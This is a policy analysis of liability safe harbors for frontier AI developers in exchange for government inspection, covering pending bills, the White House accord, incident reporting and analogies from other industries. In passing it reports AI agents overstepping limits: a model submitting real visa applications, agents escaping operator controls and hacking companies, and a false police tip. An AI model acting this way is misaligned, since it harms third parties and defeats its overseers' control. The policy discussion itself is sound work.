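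The bill could even increase what developers pay in court. Verifiers must list any "material weakness" they find, and the developer has 30 days to publish the report with limited redactions. If a disaster followed from a weakness the developer hadn't fixed, the report would be very strong evidence for the victims. The bill exempts the verifiers' reports from public records requests to the government, but that doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding them in a lawsuit.

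So the developers' benefit is preemption, which is worth little if the alternative is today's state laws. Complying with those laws costs about $10 million a year by the earlier estimate, and yearly audits plus a permanent verifier could easily cost more. Preemption is worth more to a developer that expects states to pass much harsher safety rules. The sponsors describe the benefit as a single national standard in place of a patchwork of state rules (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to overriding state safeguards and complains that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

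Senate negotiators have considered a tougher plan. Stan, citing a September 2026 Reuters report, says their draft would require developers to design their models with the goal of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of an unsafe model, though the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar are leading the talks. Klobuchar wants developers to test their models with government experts.

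The Senate draft could increase or reduce developers' exposure to private lawsuits. If injured people could sue over a breach of the new federal duty, developers would face more claims than they do now. If only the government could enforce the duty, and the law overrode state tort claims on the same subject, the law would work like a partial immunity. The negotiators had published no text when the report appeared, so nobody outside the talks could tell which outcome they intended.

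### What developers have asked for

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on September 15, 2026, that the labs were "asking for" a liability exemption, and urged both houses of Congress to refuse. He called the exemption a "blank check", according to Bracken. A few days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay urging developers to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had backed the plan.

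Amodei asked for much less than Bessent implied. He wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" while companies worked on voluntary standards. He was probably thinking of antitrust law, because competitors that agree to hold back their products risk suits for three times the damage. An antitrust waiver would let OpenAI and Anthropic discuss a joint slowdown without that risk. It would not stop a family from suing over a suicide or a business from suing over wrecked computers.

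Bessent went further in a television interview a week later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes him describing labs that warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to relieve them of liability. One Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, had called the chance low, at no more than 10% over the next decade. One researcher's upper limit is a poor reason to think that Anthropic wanted immunity.

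He also said the government would not take over responsibility from the labs. None of the safe harbors described above would require the Treasury to pay anything.

Bessent had a better case against OpenAI. The company had supported SB 3444, which would exempt developers from suits over disasters, and its head of global affairs had described relief from state rules as part of the incentive to deal with the federal government. But OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August. It seems willing to accept safety rules and to want protection from the largest lawsuits, which is roughly the bargain that safe harbor advocates envision.

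Anthropic has asked for oversight more directly. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June Amodei called for mandatory tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape control, or automate AI research. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. Whatever its motive, a developer that asks for mandatory testing doesn't need to be offered immunity to accept it. It may care much more about whether its competitors have to take the same tests.

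### Is liability the better safeguard?

Ball thinks developers would do better to accept some rules now in return for firm limits on what they can owe. Judges, juries and scholars built much of modern product liability without a vote in any legislature, and he thinks they could extend it to AI in the same way. Software companies have long avoided most injury suits through contract terms and the difficulty of proving physical harm, but he doubts that this protection will last for AI. Only a statute can overrule the courts, so he considers it riskiest for developers to defend the present situation state by state.

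Bessent answers that the threat of lawsuits is the best safeguard. This is a good argument against liability shields for ordinary injuries, because immunity would remove a developer's financial reason to prevent them, and publishing a model card wouldn't replace that incentive.

The argument is much weaker for disasters, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. Ball argues that managers also tend to ignore such extreme costs instead of spending money to prevent them. The threat of liability also works only if victims can win, and the families in the gas attack had just a 12% chance. Eastland reports that legal experts doubt existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for what AI agents do.

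Trading liability protection for inspections therefore makes the most sense for disasters, since the public would give up a weak deterrent and the inspections might prevent some disasters. SB 3444's protection covers disasters, but the bill doesn't require inspections. The FRONTIER Act requires them without granting immunity, so a legislator who can get it passed has no reason to offer immunity. If developers blocked the bill, its supporters might have to reconsider, and a cap on liability for disasters would be a more useful concession than immunity from the suits families are bringing now.

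### Leniency for companies that report incidents

The White House may have offered developers a smaller trade in November 2026. The offer began with an accident at Anthropic. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

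The administration first responded with a threat. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reported on October 9 that Anthropic's disclosures led the White House to take a more active stance. The administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that it would not tolerate delay, but it did not specify the consequences. Days later it put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the reporting process, according to Hoefer.

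A month later the task force reportedly changed its approach. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026) describes a closed White House meeting on November 12 where task force officials advised agencies to go easier on AI companies that report serious incidents. The officials argued that the old thresholds for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing important information. They wanted agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months or longer.

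The evidence for this is thin. The account comes from one official who asked not to be named because the meeting was private. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a software vendor's blog post, says the policy officially launched on November 14, which was a Saturday, but also describes a closed meeting on a Thursday. No agency seems to have announced that it will follow the advice.

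If agencies did follow it, developers would have more reason to report accidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. Anthropic could expect the State Department to notice 20 strange visa applications sooner or later. But a company whose agent briefly escapes and touches nothing may be the only one that knows, so officials will hear about it only if the company thinks reporting is safer than staying silent. Officials would still get only the company's own account, and would have no right to inspect the systems behind it.

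The promise would be worth fairly little to a developer. Federal leniency wouldn't stop a state attorney general or an injured business from suing, and either could try to subpoena the report. A report that saved a developer a $5 million federal fine might help plaintiffs win a $100 million lawsuit. Congress could reduce that risk by barring plaintiffs from using the reports as evidence while letting them prove the same facts in other ways.

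Twelve months is also short compared with the five years the federal government usually has to sue for a civil penalty. If the promise covered only cases filed within that year, a developer that reported a December 2026 accident could still face a federal penalty case in 2031. To prevent that, agencies would have to promise leniency for every incident reported during the year, regardless of when they acted on it.

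## What access does government already get without offering liability protection?

American and British officials already test some of the most capable models before release, and no developer has received liability protection in return. In June 2026 the US government also forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the broad release of one of its own. But officials have no right to work inside a developer's offices, read its internal records or examine a model that it uses only for its own research. A safe harbor would be worth offering mainly in exchange for that kind of access. Developers have another reason to refuse inspections, which would produce records that plaintiffs could use in court.

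### Testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to let an office of the US Commerce Department test their major new models before and after release. That office is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. The UK AI Security Institute tests models for the British government under promises that several developers made at a summit in November 2023.

Government testers can learn a lot about a model. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could have taken over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. OpenAI also gave the British testers versions of its models without the usual safeguards.

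Developers have good reasons to cooperate, since they get skilled testing for free, sometimes from people with classified knowledge of weapons, and can tell customers and legislators that government experts examined the model. The full agreements aren't public, but they seem to cover only models headed for release, not those kept for internal use. No law requires developers to keep their promises to allow testing. According to news reports in April 2024, most of the leading labs had still not let British testers examine their models before release, and none seems to have faced consequences.

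### Thirty days before release

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, set up a second route on June 2. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to measure how well a model can hack, then decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The aim, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, is to let defenders find and fix software flaws before attackers can exploit them.

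The order has two large gaps. It covers only hacking ability, so it would exclude a model that could help design a biological virus but was poor at hacking. Also, the 30 days never begin if a developer never intends to share the model, though the developer may ask the NSA whether a model still in development qualifies. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July was unreleased, and the order would not have required OpenAI to show it to anyone first.

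Officials reportedly finished the detailed framework in early August and declined to publish it. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, that outsiders still don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the UK institute could lose its ability to test models before release.

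A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty under the order, which expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports doubts about what companies gain by taking part. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) asked whether the government might use the review period to extract concessions, and within weeks the government had done something close to that.

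### The September accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX), along with Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and send the reports to an independent board committee.

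This arrangement covers more of the developer's work than the June framework, because the controls apply during training as well as after release. But the auditor works for the developer and reports to its board. The accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026), and it seems to give officials no right to see them. An auditor could therefore find that a company's agents kept escaping from tests without the government learning of it.

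On December 3, the companies set deadlines for themselves. By December 31 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards in place and "will aim to" have the board committee meet, a phrase quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could therefore meet every deadline without completing one.

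Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties. A state might still sue a company for deception if it publicly signed the accord and then skipped the audit, since California is already suing OpenAI over the gap between its safety promises and its conduct. The signatories gave up little because they were already taking some of these steps, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). They may also have hoped to prevent legislation, though the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

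### Export controls and delayed releases

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order and well before the framework was ready, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Under US export law, giving a foreigner controlled technology can count as an export even within the United States. Anthropic withdrew both models for all users, presumably because it couldn't check everyone's nationality. The models returned on July 1.

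For two weeks, nobody knew whether the government had singled out Anthropic (Lee, *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, 2026). Then, on June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI accepted the limits but did not want such government control over access to become permanent, according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

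Conner calls the result a de facto licensing system. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an earlier Center for American Progress article, he argues that no single step amounts to licensing, but together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that a White House official denied this to CNBC, saying the government doesn't approve private companies' releases.

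Just Security objects that the government can't require permits without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. That is probably right about a formal permit, but Anthropic got its models back in 19 days, and few lawsuits finish that fast. A developer with a new model to sell will usually find it cheaper to do what officials ask than to win in court six months later.

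Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $183 million a day. If the two models would have earned a tenth of that, 19 days without them cost about $350 million. In the earlier example, a safe harbor with the usual exclusions was worth about $150 million a year to a developer sued as often as OpenAI is now. A developer may therefore respond more to the threat of a three-week delay than to the offer of a year of liability protection.

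Threats of this kind have limits. They work best around a release, when the developer has sales to lose. Export controls restrict who may use a model but don't entitle officials to read the company's files. Political grudges can also influence how officials use these threats. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the June action had more to do with the administration's feud with Anthropic than with the model. The limits on GPT-5.6 weaken that theory, but a developer that fears arbitrary treatment will still be careful about what it shows the government. Developers might give the government some access in exchange for a published, predictable release process, which wouldn't reduce what injured people can recover.

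### Contracts and incident reports

The government can also get access as a customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and it can write testing or inspection rights into agreements like these. TechTarget suggests that joining the June framework may be an unofficial requirement for companies with federal contracts. For OpenAI, $200 million is only 0.4% of a year's revenue, so losing the contract would hurt less than a delayed model. The Pentagon's stronger threat is to designate a company a "supply chain risk", which could lead other contractors to drop its products. It has been fighting in court since February 2026 to apply that label to Anthropic, after a dispute over contract terms.

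Incident reports are a weaker source of information. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the White House says developers must disclose incidents immediately, but no federal law clearly requires it. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI took a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked.

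In October, three federal agencies asked for much more in a set of voluntary practices. According to Hoefer, the practices define a "control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and gets past its operator's controls, even if no one outside the company is affected. They also create channels for reporting near misses. The practices therefore cover models that a developer uses only internally, though officials still get only what the company chooses to tell them. The reported offer of leniency may encourage companies to come forward.

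Developers sometimes volunteer far more sensitive information. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and that they had told the US government before the public. They had an obvious reason to, because the government could help fix the problem.

The EU can compel AI developers to give it access, and it offered them no protection from lawsuits in return. Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue, which would be $1.5 billion for a company that takes in $50 billion. After OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in, the office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation.

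### What officials still can't see

| Arrangement | What US officials see | Does it cover models used only inside the company? | If a developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing agreements | The model, before and after release | Apparently not | No legal penalty |
| June 2026 framework | Models with strong hacking skills, up to 30 days before partners get them | Only if the developer volunteers them | No formal penalty, but officials can make a release difficult |
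| September 2026 accord | Nothing by right | Yes, but the reports go to the board | No penalty |
| Federal incident practices | The company's own account | Yes | No penalty |

Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a think tank, says that voluntary reports have not been enough. Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting with the power to investigate, and more visibility into how companies use models internally. OpenAI's 80-odd losses of control during testing support this view, because a government tester who received the finished model 30 days before its release would have learned little about them. An inspector working at the company could have read the logs that week, asked engineers why the filters were off, and seen whether anyone fixed the problem.

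This access would cost a developer money even if the inspectors found nothing wrong. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose six inspectors work at a developer's offices all year, and 50 employees who cost $500,000 each spend a fifth of their time helping them. That time costs the developer $5 million. Suppose the inspectors' questions also delay four new models that year by a week each. If each model would bring in $300 million a month, about $280 million of revenue arrives late. If a quarter of that is lost for good because customers switch to a competitor, the developer loses another $70 million.

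The cost of a leak is harder to estimate. If there were a 1% chance each year that an inspector leaked a training method, and losing it cost the company $10 billion, the expected loss would be $100 million a year. That would bring the total to $175 million a year, slightly more than the limited safe harbor was worth at the current rate of suits.

Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Inspectors who follow a model from the start may cause less delay than testers who first see it a month before launch. Records are less likely to leak if inspectors read them on the company's computers and take no copies. The June order already promises confidentiality and protection of intellectual property, although Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) advises developers to weigh the competitive risks before taking part. Anthropic also worries because the government that would send the inspectors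 is fighting it in court, and better security won't solve that.

### When an inspection becomes evidence

Suppose an inspector writes a memo in March saying that a developer's test agents could reach the internet through an internal software service. The developer plans to fix this in the summer. In June an agent escapes by that route and wrecks the computers of 300 businesses, which sue. They can demand the memo from the developer and use it to show that the company knew of the danger. Without it, they would have to show that a careful company would have noticed.

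In the earlier example of an escaped agent, the businesses had a 70% chance of proving carelessness and a 54% chance of winning overall. If the memo raised their chance of proving carelessness to 95%, their chance of winning would rise to 73%, and the developer's expected payment would rise from $108 million to $146 million. A jury that thought executives had ignored the warning could also award punitive damages. This extra cost is small when the developer fixes the fault promptly, because the memo then helps show that it took reasonable care.

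The October practices create the same problem. They include keeping logs that nobody can alter, finding the cause of each incident and writing a report afterward. Hoefer warns that a candid report could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Even the dates of an incident can be used against a developer. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained about the delay. If the tip had led to an arrest, a lawyer would have started with those three dates.

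Developers may overestimate how much inspections would add to their liability exposure, because damaging records exist anyway. In September, *The New York Times* drew on company emails to report that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). OpenAI already faces a class action over the break-in, and the plaintiffs can ask for those emails. But an inspector's memo would probably do more damage in front of a jury, because OpenAI couldn't dismiss it as one unhappy employee's opinion.

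### Protecting the findings instead of the company

A legislature could keep inspectors' findings out of court while preserving victims' right to sue, as suggested earlier for incident reports. Courts already treat repairs similarly. If a company fixes a machine after an accident, the victim generally can't use the repair to prove that the company was careless, because allowing this would discourage repairs.

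The case for narrow protection is that it removes a legal risk that the inspection itself creates. If the inspector would never have come without the protection, victims lose nothing they would otherwise have had. Narrow protection should also be easier to pass than immunity, since Treasury Secretary Bessent's refusal to exempt the labs from liability doesn't obviously apply to a rule about one kind of document.

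The objection to shielding inspection findings from plaintiffs is that victims of AI already struggle to learn what happened inside a company, and the inspector's memo may be the clearest account of it. A developer could also abuse the rule by letting inspectors run the tests most likely to go badly, so that the worst results ended up in protected files. Legislators could reduce both problems by protecting only the inspectors' own notes and reports. Plaintiffs could still get the developer's logs and emails, and could question its engineers under oath about the same facts. Attorney-client privilege works this way. In Upjohn Co. v. United States (1981), the Supreme Court said that the privilege covers what a client tells a lawyer but not the underlying facts. If Congress could make inspections compulsory, however, there would be much less reason to protect the findings.

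Narrow protection probably wouldn't attract developers by itself. It cancels the $38 million that the memo added in the example, but it doesn't compensate developers for delay or lost secrets, and it leaves every existing lawsuit in place. Broad immunity is worth much more on paper, but the main immunity proposals exclude reckless conduct. A memo showing that the developer knew of a danger and did nothing is about the best evidence of recklessness a plaintiff could find. A developer that accepted inspections in exchange for immunity might lose the immunity because of the inspections. Its lawyers would surely notice this and ask for the findings to be protected as well.

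One compromise is to let plaintiffs use an inspector's finding only if the developer hasn't fixed the fault within 90 days. In the example, the developer would have had until June to close the route to the internet, and a strong financial reason to do it by then.

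## Has liability protection brought firms under oversight in other industries?

Liability protection has persuaded many American security companies to let a federal agency review their products. More than 1,000 products have passed that review, which the SAFETY Act of 2002 set up, even though the protection has never clearly worked in court. A 2015 law protects companies that share data about cyberattacks, but participation in the main federal program fell by about two-thirds in four years while the protection stayed the same. Nobody seems to have measured whether a similar incentive in Ohio improved companies' data security. Vaccine makers got the strongest protection, in 1986, but they didn't have to volunteer for anything in return.

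Nuclear operators, banks and makers of medical devices are poorer comparisons, because most of them need the government's permission to do business at all.

### Anti-terrorism products

After the September 11 attacks, a company that made bomb detectors or guarded airports could imagine owing billions of dollars if terrorists got past its equipment or guards. The SAFETY Act limits what a seller owes after an act of terrorism if the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has approved its product or service. DHS's official list, *Approved Technologies*, includes the unarmed guards and screeners of Covenant Aviation Security, which won approval in March 2020.

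DHS grants two levels of protection. The lower level, designation, lasts five years. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends*, it limits the seller's liability to an approved level of insurance, sends any lawsuit to federal court and rules out punitive damages. For example, DHS might require a designated company that guards a stadium to carry $50 million of insurance. If terrorists killed 200 fans and juries awarded $6 million for each death, the company's insurer would pay $50 million of the $1.2 billion total, and the families would get nothing more from the company.

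Certification, the higher level, lets a seller use the government contractor defense, according to the Government Technology and Services Coalition's *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012). That defense normally protects companies that built something to the government's specifications. Courts presume that it applies to a certified product, and plaintiffs can defeat it only by showing fraud or willful misconduct in what the seller told DHS. The company guarding the stadium would then probably owe nothing. Applicants have a strong reason to be honest, since they could lose the defense by lying to DHS.

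SAFETY Act applicants have to give DHS data on how well the product works, its record in use and their insurance. *The SAFETY Act As Important a Tool as Ever* (2018), by the law firm Venable, describes companies writing down their procedures, tightening their hiring requirements and setting up quality control to qualify. DHS also considers whether the seller's potential liability is extremely large or impossible to estimate, and whether the seller would probably keep the product off the market without protection. Frontier developers would easily satisfy DHS about their potential liability, but they would struggle to argue that they would keep products off the market, because they have been selling chatbots for years without protection.

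The 1,000 approvals are the best evidence that companies will open their products to officials in exchange for legal protection, but they probably overstate the appeal of that protection. Stadium owners would have hired guards and installed metal detectors anyway. Approval also helps companies sell, so it is unclear how many would have applied for the legal protection alone. DHS puts certified products on a public list, and the Los Angeles Times' *MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors* (2018) reported that Contemporary Services Corporation, which guards concerts, displayed its designation prominently on its website. Software companies have been slower to apply. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS* (2024) reported that DHS officials acknowledged few companies had certification for cybersecurity products, though the officials expected more.

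The best-known attempt to use the act in court saved MGM Resorts little, if anything. In 2017, a gunman in an MGM hotel attacked a Las Vegas concert where MGM's contractor, Contemporary Services, provided security. In July 2018, MGM sued survivors, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing because DHS had approved the contractor's services (Pashkoff (2018), in *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism*).

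MGM's argument had two weaknesses. The act applies only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that an attack was an act of terrorism, and no secretary had done so for a mass shooting, according to Venable (2018). MGM was in effect asking eight judges to make a decision that the statute leaves to the secretary. The act also leaves a customer that uses an approved product responsible for its own negligence, according to PSPA's summary of the act, *Safety Act Designation*. The survivors blamed the hotel as well as the concert's guards, because the gunman had carried an arsenal up to his room.

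Brian Finch, a Washington lawyer, called the case the act's first test in 15 years and thought MGM was wrong, according to the ABA Journal's *MGM Resorts uses an obscure law*. MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million before any court decided whether the act applied.

A frontier developer would have good reason to discount a safe harbor if an official had to decide after a disaster whether it applied, because the decision would come when the public was angriest at the developer.

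### Sharing data about cyberattacks

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires much less of companies. If a bank notices hackers attacking it from a particular internet address, it can share the address with the government or other banks without risking a lawsuit for doing so. It must first remove personal information unrelated to the threat. The protection extends to antitrust law, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), so it resembles the waiver for safety conversations that Anthropic's chief executive requested in 2026. Officials learn about the bank's attackers but very little about how good its defenses are.

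DHS launched a free system in 2016 that passes this data among its participants automatically. The department's inspector general has reviewed it several times, most recently in *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), which gives these figures:

| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Pieces of threat data shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | not given |
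| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

The inspector general's 2024 report blamed much of the decline on the DHS agency that runs the system. The agency had no strategy for recruiting participants and stopped promoting the system in May 2022 without explanation, according to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*. One major organization discovered the system only through its own research. The amount of data fell sharply, largely because a federal agency stopped contributing over unspecified security concerns.

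The recovery in 2024 depended on one cybersecurity firm, which joined that March and supplied 89% of the data in the collection open to all participants. If the firm left, the total could collapse again.

Participants have also had trouble using the information they receive. Mondaq's *IG Report Finds Cyber Info Sharing Works But Barriers Remain* describes an earlier finding that the system sends all participants the same feed, so a hospital may have to search through threats to power companies to find the threats relevant to it.

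None of these reasons concerns liability. Companies had the same legal protection in 2016, 2020 and 2024, so it can't explain why participation more than tripled and then fell by about two-thirds. The protection may still be necessary, since some companies might never have joined without it. The counts also miss some sharing, because some participants are industry associations that pass the data on to their members, and because companies can share through other federal programs. The *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General, 2025) lists several of these programs.

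Congress has since let the law lapse twice, which provides a rough test of whether companies need its protection. The law expired on September 30, 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November 12. It lapsed again for several days after January 30, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call in October that he hadn't seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share. This is one person's impression, and companies may have kept sharing because they expected Congress to protect them retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed.

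Companies clearly still value the cyber threat-sharing law. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. A long-term renewal has bipartisan support, but Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked it because he wants to add a provision against government pressure on social media companies. An AI developer's lawyers would notice that even a popular liability shield now lasts only a few months at a time. If a developer's shield expired, officials would still know what they had learned from inspecting its systems.

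### Ohio's defense for companies with good data security

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives companies an affirmative defense when people sue them in tort over a data breach. A company qualifies if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized standard, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Ohio was the first state to pass such a law, and several others followed, according to Wilson Elser's *States Enact Safe Harbor Laws That Provide Affirmative Defenses*. Texas's 2025 version protects only companies with fewer than 250 employees, and only from punitive damages.

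The Ohio defense has two limits. *Ohio Enacts Unique Safe Harbor to Reduce Data Breach Litigation Risks* notes that it doesn't apply to claims for breach of contract or violation of a statute, so customers who signed a contract may still be able to sue. A company may also struggle to prove that it complied, because some of the standards have no certification process, as the law firm ZwillGen points out. If a hospital had followed the standard everywhere except on one old server, its expert and the patients' expert could disagree over whether that counted as reasonable conformity.

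No published study seems to have measured whether Ohio's 2018 law led more companies to adopt security programs. This would be hard to measure because companies don't apply for the defense or register with the state, so Ohio has no list of companies that use it. A researcher could survey companies in Ohio and a neighboring state before and after 2018, but insurers and large customers were demanding better security in both states during those years.

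The incentive is probably weak for a company that doesn't already have a program. In an invented example, a hospital has a 5% chance each year of a breach that leads to $10 million in claims, and a 40% chance of losing the lawsuit. If the defense cut the chance of losing to 20%, it would save the hospital $100,000 a year on average. That saving alone would not justify a program that cost $300,000 a year, but a hospital that already had one would get it for free. Illinois's SB 3444 would likewise reward developers largely for documents that California already requires.

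Ohio officials get no access in exchange for the defense. Only a judge or jury examines the company's program, and only after a breach.

### Vaccine makers and ruinous liability

In the early 1980s, parents began to sue the makers of DTP, a vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, which they blamed for seizures and brain damage. The Supreme Court summarized the history in Bruesewitz v. Wyeth (2011). Plaintiffs filed only nine product liability suits against DTP makers between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew from the market. The third, Lederle, estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of vaccine.

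At OpenAI's current revenue, the same ratio would mean $10 trillion of claims, while the injury suits now pending against it might cost less than 1% of a year's revenue. Anthropic came much closer to Lederle's position in 2025, at least by its own account. It told a court it might owe $1 trillion over pirated books, which was also about 200 times its annualized revenue, but it settled for 30% of a year's revenue. Lederle's estimate may have exaggerated the danger in the same way, since companies usually pay far less than their potential liability. The two withdrawals are better evidence of how serious the threat was, because those companies gave up sales.

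Congress responded with the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986. People who believe a vaccine injured them must first bring a claim to a federal program, which can pay them without proof that anyone was careless. A tax on each dose funds the awards. Claimants can reject the program's decision and sue the manufacturer, but a manufacturer that made the vaccine properly and gave proper warnings isn't liable for unavoidable side effects.

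Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures as a baby after a DTP shot in 1992. The program denied her claim, and her parents sued, arguing that the manufacturer could have sold a safer design. In 2011 the Supreme Court held 6–2 that the act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that nobody would then make sure manufacturers improve their designs as science advances. The majority thought that federal regulators and the compensation program provided enough pressure.

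The Food and Drug Administration already licensed vaccines and inspected the factories, and a company that refused couldn't sell vaccines, so manufacturers did not get this protection by agreeing to inspections. The act added duties to keep records and report injuries, but these were also compulsory, and every maker of a covered vaccine got the protection. In effect, Congress limited lawsuits to keep vaccines available and gave injured children an easier way to collect compensation.

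The episode also suggests that officials can't always demand more from a company when its liability exposure is larger. Lederle was in serious danger, but the country depended on its vaccine, so Congress was under pressure to help. If lawsuits threatened to close a frontier developer that hospitals and the military relied on, it might likewise get relief without offering any new access.

### Threat, certainty and burden

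| Law | Threat to companies | Certainty of the protection | What companies must do | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act (2002) | Rare attacks that could bankrupt a seller | Low, because it depends on the secretary's decision after the attack | Submit product data for review, and reapply every five years | More than 1,000 products |
| Cybersecurity law (2015) | Modest, from suits over sharing data | High until 2025, then renewed for months at a time | Remove personal information | 252 nonfederal participants in 2020, 87 in 2024 |
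| Ohio's law (2018) | Varies with the size of the breach | Moderate, because the company must prove compliance | Keep a written security program | Unknown |
| Vaccine act (1986) | Up to 200 times annual sales, by one maker's estimate | High, and the Supreme Court read it broadly | Obey rules that apply to every maker | Not voluntary |

The SAFETY Act attracted plenty of applicants, probably because it combines protection against ruinous liability with a government approval that sellers can show to customers. Its protection is the least dependable of the four, so how certain the protection is doesn't explain the uptake. A light burden doesn't guarantee participation either, because most of the organizations in the cyberattack program left even though it was free and revealed little about them.

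Like SAFETY Act applicants, frontier developers face a small chance of enormous claims that insurers are reluctant to cover, and some of their business customers might pay more for a model that government experts had approved. But a guard service changes little in five years, while developers replace their models every few months, so a review like DHS's would soon be out of date. SAFETY Act applicants also submit information about products they want to sell, whereas the AI models that officials most need to inspect may never be for sale.

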